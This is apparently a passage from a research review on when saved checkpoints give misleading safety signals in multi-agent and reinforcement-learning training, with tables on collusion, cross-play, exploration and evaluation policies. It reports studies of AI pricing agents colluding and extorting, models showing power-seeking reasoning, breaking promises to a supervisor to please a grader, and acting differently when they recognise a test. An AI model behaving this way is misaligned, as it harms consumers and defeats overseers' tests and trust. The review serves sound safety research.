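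There is also less reason to expect a straight path when several agents are learning. When a partner changes its top-rated action, an agent's own estimates can immediately start drifting in a different direction, and agents in a cycle return to earlier states. A line fitted to early training would then predict a state the agents never reach.

### When the advantage depends on the others

The growth law measures a behaviour's advantage once and projects it forwards, but among learning agents that advantage changes. In Tran and Yu's market, a 10 per cent price cut made money against a rival that didn't respond but lost money against one that copied it. If a rival learns to copy price cuts during training, training switches from amplifying undercutting to suppressing it, and a forecast made at the start of the run wrongly predicts that undercutting will keep growing.

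A forecast can also err in the other direction, by underestimating cooperation. In the Stag Hunt of Geng and colleagues, the advantage of cooperating is $3q - 1$, where $q$ is the probability that the partner cooperates. When $q$ is 0.3, the advantage is $-0.1$, so the forecast is that cooperation will die out. If something then raises $q$ to 0.4, the advantage becomes $0.2$, and the forecast is that cooperation will spread.

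Behaviours that are rewarded only when the partner does the same, as many forms of collusion are, can have much longer plateaus than the growth law suggests. Suppose both agents change together and the advantage is proportional to $p$, reaching the fixed value in the earlier table only when everyone shows the behaviour. Growth then follows $p^3(1-p)^2$. The rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent takes about 550 times as long as with a fixed advantage, while the rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes only about three times as long. The measured advantage would be almost zero at the start, and Reflection AI's rule of thumb is that such behaviours stay at their initial frequency.

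Hammond and colleagues suggest that interaction with other adaptive agents can strengthen the selection pressures on an AI system, especially where it needs to cooperate or compete. If so, $g$ may grow during multi-agent training as well as change sign. The law is more likely to hold when the partner is frozen. For example, Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, which couldn't learn to recognise a false account of the rules.

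A developer can partly correct for this by measuring the advantage against a range of partners instead of only the current one. In the Stag Hunt, tests against partners that cooperate 10, 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the time would show that the advantage changes sign at a cooperation rate of one third. Choosing the range is difficult because it has to include the partners that training will eventually produce, and their behaviour is part of what the developer is trying to predict.

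## When does a checkpoint give a misleading safety signal?

Most safety tests examine a saved checkpoint. The result describes how one set of parameters behaves with the partners and situations the tester chose. It becomes misleading when a developer uses it to judge other points in training, other partners, or agents that are still learning.

### Changes between tests

Suppose a harmful phase lasts for $d$ episodes and a developer tests a checkpoint every $s$ episodes. If the phase is equally likely to start at any point between two tests, the chance that a test falls inside it is $d/s$, up to a maximum of 1. In the commons game, where harvesting went from clumsy to destructive and then recovered through conflict, the destructive phase took about 600 episodes to run its course. For a phase of that length:

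| Episodes between tests | Chance that a test falls in the phase |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 600 | 100% |
| 200 | 100%, with at least three tests |

Tests at episodes 0, 2,000 and 4,000 would have missed this decline, because it ran from about episode 900 to about episode 1,500. A developer with several runs can improve the chance of catching such a decline, without adding tests, by staggering them across runs. If five runs decline at about the same time, and each run's tests come 400 episodes later than the previous run's, at least one test will fall during the decline.

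A temporary phase may do no harm if it ends before deployment. It matters if the agents already act outside a simulation, or if the developer stops training before the phase ends.

A test run before a lasting shift gives no information about behaviour after it. Goll and colleagues' Q-learners would have passed a test of cooperation at almost any point in two million steps. An early test can also make a remedy look more effective than it is in the long run. In the markets of Arslan and colleagues where sellers could see each other's prices, changing partners kept prices down at first, but most of this benefit had gone after a million rounds.

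### Behaviour too rare to appear

If a behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of independent trials, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that a clean result still allows at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials without a bad case, the true rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. Under the growth law for GRPO, a behaviour at that rate takes about 331 time units (the same units as before) to reach 10 per cent of answers, and only about 27 more to reach 90 per cent.

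The wait before take-off is roughly $1/p$ units, so $n$ clean trials give assurance for only about $n/3$ units of further training. Assurance for 1,000 units would require 3,000 clean trials, and would hold only if the behaviour's advantage stayed constant.

Repeated tests can be useful even if they miss the behaviour at its rarest. Once it reaches 1 per cent, a test of 1,000 trials is almost certain to include at least one case, and the behaviour takes about another 95 units to reach 10 per cent. Tests every 90 units would therefore give some warning.

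These figures assume independent trials. If 1,000 moves come from 50 games of 20 rounds, and an agent either deceives its partner throughout a game or not at all, there are only 50 independent trials and the bound is about 6 per cent.

### Partners the agents did not train with

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn trained pairs of Q-learners as sellers in a market modelled on that of Calvano and colleagues. By the usual tests, the sellers were colluding after training. Their average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on their costs, and when the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other punished it and prices gradually recovered.

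The researchers then took one seller from each of two separately trained pairs, froze their strategies and put the two sellers in the same market. Although only the rival was new, average profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there however long the sellers played. When the rival's costs also differed from those in training, the index was on average 72 per cent lower than in training.

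Collusion broke down because each pair had learned its own way to punish a price cut and return to the high price. Two pairs could settle on the same price and still react differently to a cut. In one example, the first pair returned to the high price from any starting point, while the second could get stuck elsewhere. When Eschenbaum and colleagues mixed sellers from these two pairs, none of the new pairs could settle on the high price that both original pairs had charged.

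Researchers call a test with unfamiliar partners cross-play. Eschenbaum and colleagues summarise the result as a proportional loss,

$$\frac{D-O}{D}$$

where $D$ is the average score with training partners and $O$ is the average with strangers. The same measure works for cooperation rates or any other score that is positive in training.

Simplifying the sellers so that each could see only its own last price made their high prices more robust. In some of the markets, those prices survived a change of rival. This isn't collusion in the strict sense, because sellers that can't see a rival's price cut can't punish it.

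Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether collusion could return if sellers adapt to a new rival within a realistic time. They ran 500 training games to produce 1,000 pretrained pricing policies, then sorted the policies by how well they had done with their training partners and how well they held up against an opponent that exploits them as much as possible. Each seller then chose a type of policy and a learning rate, and the sellers played 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

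The researchers looked for equilibria among these choices, in which neither firm would gain by picking a different type of policy or learning rate:

| Sellers | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Training partners, or sellers with identical random starting policies | Can exceed 0.80 |
| New rivals, both firms choosing the same option | About 0.70 |
| New rivals, both firms choosing at random among three options | About 0.50 |
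| New rivals with unequal costs | Collusion did not persist |

Luo and colleagues also found that frozen sellers from different pairs could earn less than competitive profits. The main difference from the first study is therefore whether sellers keep learning. In the equilibrium with an index of 0.70, sellers kept learning at a rate of 0.5, which is high enough to revise a strategy quickly.

This result depends on the experiment's settings. Collusion was weaker over 3,000 rounds, or when sellers started with pessimistic estimates of what cooperation would earn. When both sellers' costs were 0.8 instead of 1, the pure-strategy equilibrium consisted of policies that had colluded little in training.

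A test's result can depend as much on the starting position as on the partner. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini over 50 rounds, with four possible prices. With no history of earlier play and no advice on strategy, the model charged the competitive price unless the game began at collusive prices, so a tester who always started the game at low prices would have seen only competitive pricing.

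Theory also suggests that the number of sellers matters. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, studied markets where the lowest price wins all the customers and prices range from 0 to 1. AI sellers hold the price high in equilibrium until a person takes over from one of them and follows a simple strategy with low regret. If that seller had been earning no more than the median profit, the average market price afterwards is at most

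$$\frac{\ln N + 1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of sellers. The limit is 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred, but 0.85 with two, so a single newcomer may hardly lower prices in a small market. The limit also disappears if the AI sellers can recognise which seller has changed and adjust their strategies to it.

A checkpoint can look safe with its training partners but be unsafe with strangers, or the reverse. The networks that Meulemans and colleagues trained, for example, cooperated with each other but extorted ordinary learners. Sellers that collude only with their training partners look safe in cross-play, where they are tested with agents they did not train with, but they are not safe if two firms buy their software from one supplier and receive policies that trained together. Neither test is always the more cautious one, so a developer needs to run both and report the results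 separately.

### Tests without exploration

Testers often switch exploration off so that the score reflects only what an agent has learned. This also removes the accidents that would reveal how the agent reacts when something goes wrong.

Take two agents that play grim trigger and two that play Pavlov, both starting from mutual cooperation. Now suppose that exploration reverses each agent's move in 1 per cent of rounds, independently of the other's:

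| Both agents play | Mutual cooperation without exploration | Long-run mutual cooperation with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 100% of rounds | 0.5% of rounds |
| Pavlov | 100% of rounds | 96% of rounds |

Once cooperation has broken down, grim trigger recovers only if both agents cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens once in 10,000 rounds. A short test could miss the difference even with exploration on, because the first accident comes after about 50 rounds on average. Two out of three 20-round tests would contain no accidents.

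Language models have a similar setting called greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the token to which it assigns the highest probability. A deceptive answer that the model would give one time in five under normal sampling may then never appear, however many times the tester repeats the question.

To avoid a misleading safety signal, testers should run the checkpoint both with exploration off and with exploration at the level planned for deployment. They should also force agents to deviate from their usual behaviour instead of waiting for deviations to happen by chance.

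### Scores that hide the strategy

Models with equal scores can use different strategies. Two of Tran and Yu's models earned the same profits, but only one punished price cuts. A forced-deviation test can distinguish such models, but it covers only the deviations the tester thinks of.

Luo and colleagues use a broader test. They freeze a policy, calculate the opponent strategy that earns the most against it, and then see how the policy fares. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent playing Pavlov scored 58 with its training partner and one playing tit-for-tat scored 60. Against the opponents that did best against them, tit-for-tat still scored 60 but Pavlov scored only 12. (With their payoffs, unlike those of Bertrand and colleagues, constant defection is profitable against Pavlov.)

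A developer can calculate the best opponent against a frozen policy exactly if the policy is a small table, but has to train an opponent if it is a neural network. If the trained opponent finds no weakness, that may only mean it trained for too short a time.

### Agents that go on learning

A test of a frozen agent may not apply if the deployed agent keeps learning. In the market studied by Eschenbaum and colleagues, frozen sellers priced competitively on average against new rivals. Sellers that kept updating their estimates earned above-competitive profits within the first 1,000 rounds, even without exploration. They eventually restored a fairly high level of collusion, though Eschenbaum and colleagues think this would usually take too long in a real market. The high learning rates in the study by Luo and colleagues make that delay less reassuring.

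To check for this, a developer can copy the checkpoint, let the copy learn under the conditions planned for deployment, and test it again. The copy should learn for at least as long as the deployed agent will run before its next test. An agent that stores written notes needs the same check even if its weights are frozen.

### What saved checkpoints of language models show

Two studies from 2026 tested language models at several points in reinforcement learning. Neither trained agents together, so they can inform when and how to test models, but they provide no evidence of social phase transitions.

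*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on the same 76 tasks. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed reasoning associated with seeking power or avoiding control, such as evading shutdown, deceiving people or only appearing to be aligned.

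The first checkpoint came after supervised training on example answers and the second after training on preferences between answers. The other 14 came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some of the results were:

| Checkpoint | Answers with such reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
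| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

A developer who tested only the first and last checkpoints would have concluded that the rate fell by half and missed the rise in between. Testing only at step 200 would have suggested the opposite trend.

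The peak at step 200 is weak evidence of a sudden change. It is 12 percentage points above step 175, but that is a difference of only nine tasks, and the intervals overlap widely. Alparslan and colleagues' two judges agreed on only 55 per cent of the answers at step 200, compared with 88 per cent for the final model. Most of the early rise also came before reinforcement learning began.

The later decline is better supported because it continues across several checkpoints. Thirteen tasks that showed such reasoning after supervised training no longer showed it at the end of training, while three changed the other way. The abstract reports $p = 0.015$ for this decline and the main text reports $p = 0.009$, but both are below the usual threshold of 0.05. The tests used greedy decoding and cut answers off at a fixed length. If the model's reasoning grew longer during training, more answers may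 have been cut off before the model reached a conclusion, which could account for part of the decline.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined why a model behaves well at a given checkpoint. They used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They asked whether the model follows the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, when the grader rewards something different from what the developer wants.

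They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them further on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, in a task that it could complete only with that tool. They broke the promise at these rates:

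| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

If a test implied that the grader rewards honesty, the late checkpoint would look safer than the early one, breaking 9 per cent of its promises instead of 24. Comparing the two copies indicates that the late checkpoint is less safe, because its honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader.

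Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training. The strength of the trend varied between tasks, and all the o3 checkpoints came from one run. The extra training also changes the model being tested. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

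A model may also act differently when it recognises a test, and some models in this study sided with users because they thought they were being tested. In a summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers call for auditing checkpoints during training, not only after deployment.

### When checkpoints are informative

Checkpoint tests are much more reliable when behaviour changes slowly, tests are frequent and the agent's partners stay the same. Suppose a rate can change by at most $r$ per update, and two tests $s$ updates apart give rates of $a$ and $b$. Ignoring sampling error, the highest rate it can have reached in between is

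$$\frac{a+b+rs}{2}$$

Suppose two tests 100 updates apart both give a rate of 2 per cent. If the rate changes by at most $r = 0.01$ percentage points per update, it cannot have exceeded 2.5 per cent between the tests. A developer might estimate $r$ from earlier runs, although this fails for learners that switch actions as soon as one action's estimated value overtakes another's.

A developer can also check whether the tests are close enough together by leaving one out and predicting its result from its neighbours. In the OLMo results, a straight line between steps 800 and 1,375 predicts a rate of 20 per cent at step 1,050, where the actual rate was 18 per cent. The same method predicts 35 per cent at step 200, where the actual rate was 46 per cent. The later checkpoints are therefore close enough together to represent the training between them. Around step 200, the developer would need more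 tasks to reduce the noise or more checkpoints to see whether the peak is real.

Fixed partners help because they remove one source of change. If an agent is deployed with frozen weights and the same frozen partners as in the test, a large sample of ordinary play is strong evidence of how it will behave. Few deployments meet these conditions, but some internal uses of AI agents may come close.

### A test plan

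The remedies fit together into a plan that a developer can scale to the budget:

1. Save checkpoints often, but test only some of them at first. If two successive tests differ, test the saved checkpoint halfway between them and keep halving the gap. With tests 2,000 episodes apart and a checkpoint saved every 50, six extra tests locate a single lasting change to within 50 episodes. Halving doesn't work for a temporary phase, which calls for regular tests spaced more closely than the shortest phase of concern.
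2. Repeat the training with several seeds. If one run in five develops a harmful strategy, five runs have a 67 per cent chance of including at least one case, and 14 runs have a 96 per cent chance.
3. Test the agents in cross-play as well as with their training partners. Ten runs with two roles give ten pairs that trained together and 90 pairs of strangers. The partners should also include the systems or people expected in deployment, and an opponent trained to exploit the agent.
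4. Run forced-deviation tests on the checkpoints before and after each change, from several starting positions.
5. Continue training from a copy, once with the partners frozen and once with them learning.

Training a frontier model 14 times would be too expensive. Several short runs branching from one checkpoint cost much less, but they can't show what would have happened if training had gone differently before that checkpoint.

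### What developers require during training

Developers' safety policies have covered the timing of tests for several years. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its overview *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies typically call for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment.

According to the forum article *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2023 policy required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed this as safer than the longer intervals in Anthropic's policy at the time. It noted that in-context learning had emerged fully within a fivefold increase in compute, so a new danger might emerge within a threefold increase. Even doubling may be too long an interval, because a reinforcement learning stage that adds 20 per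 cent to the compute already spent on a model can pass entirely between two tests.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach the "High" capability level, and also during development for those that reach "Critical". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls for scalable evaluations that allow more frequent testing, because models can now improve without a major new training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place" at any stage, including during development, so it permits tests during training but does not require them.

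Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for public reports on the risks its models pose at the time of publication. For models that could automate AI research, its plans include systematic alignment assessments that draw on the study of the model's internals, as well as adversarial tests of the auditing methods.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways that existing pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training". OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest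 planned run was still on hold while it studied smaller ones.

The August announcement also describes automated monitoring of training runs in which capable models use tools. Continuous monitoring helps cover the gaps between tests, and it uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. But it can detect only what the model does in training, not how it would treat partners it hasn't met. The announcement doesn't specify how often to test alignment or mention cross-play.

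In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards by stage, with secure containment during research and alignment tests under internal deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further and argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The decision to continue depends on how the next stretch of training will change the model, so tests of the current checkpoint would be only part of the evidence. Short trial runs from a copy of the checkpoint would test for those changes more directly.
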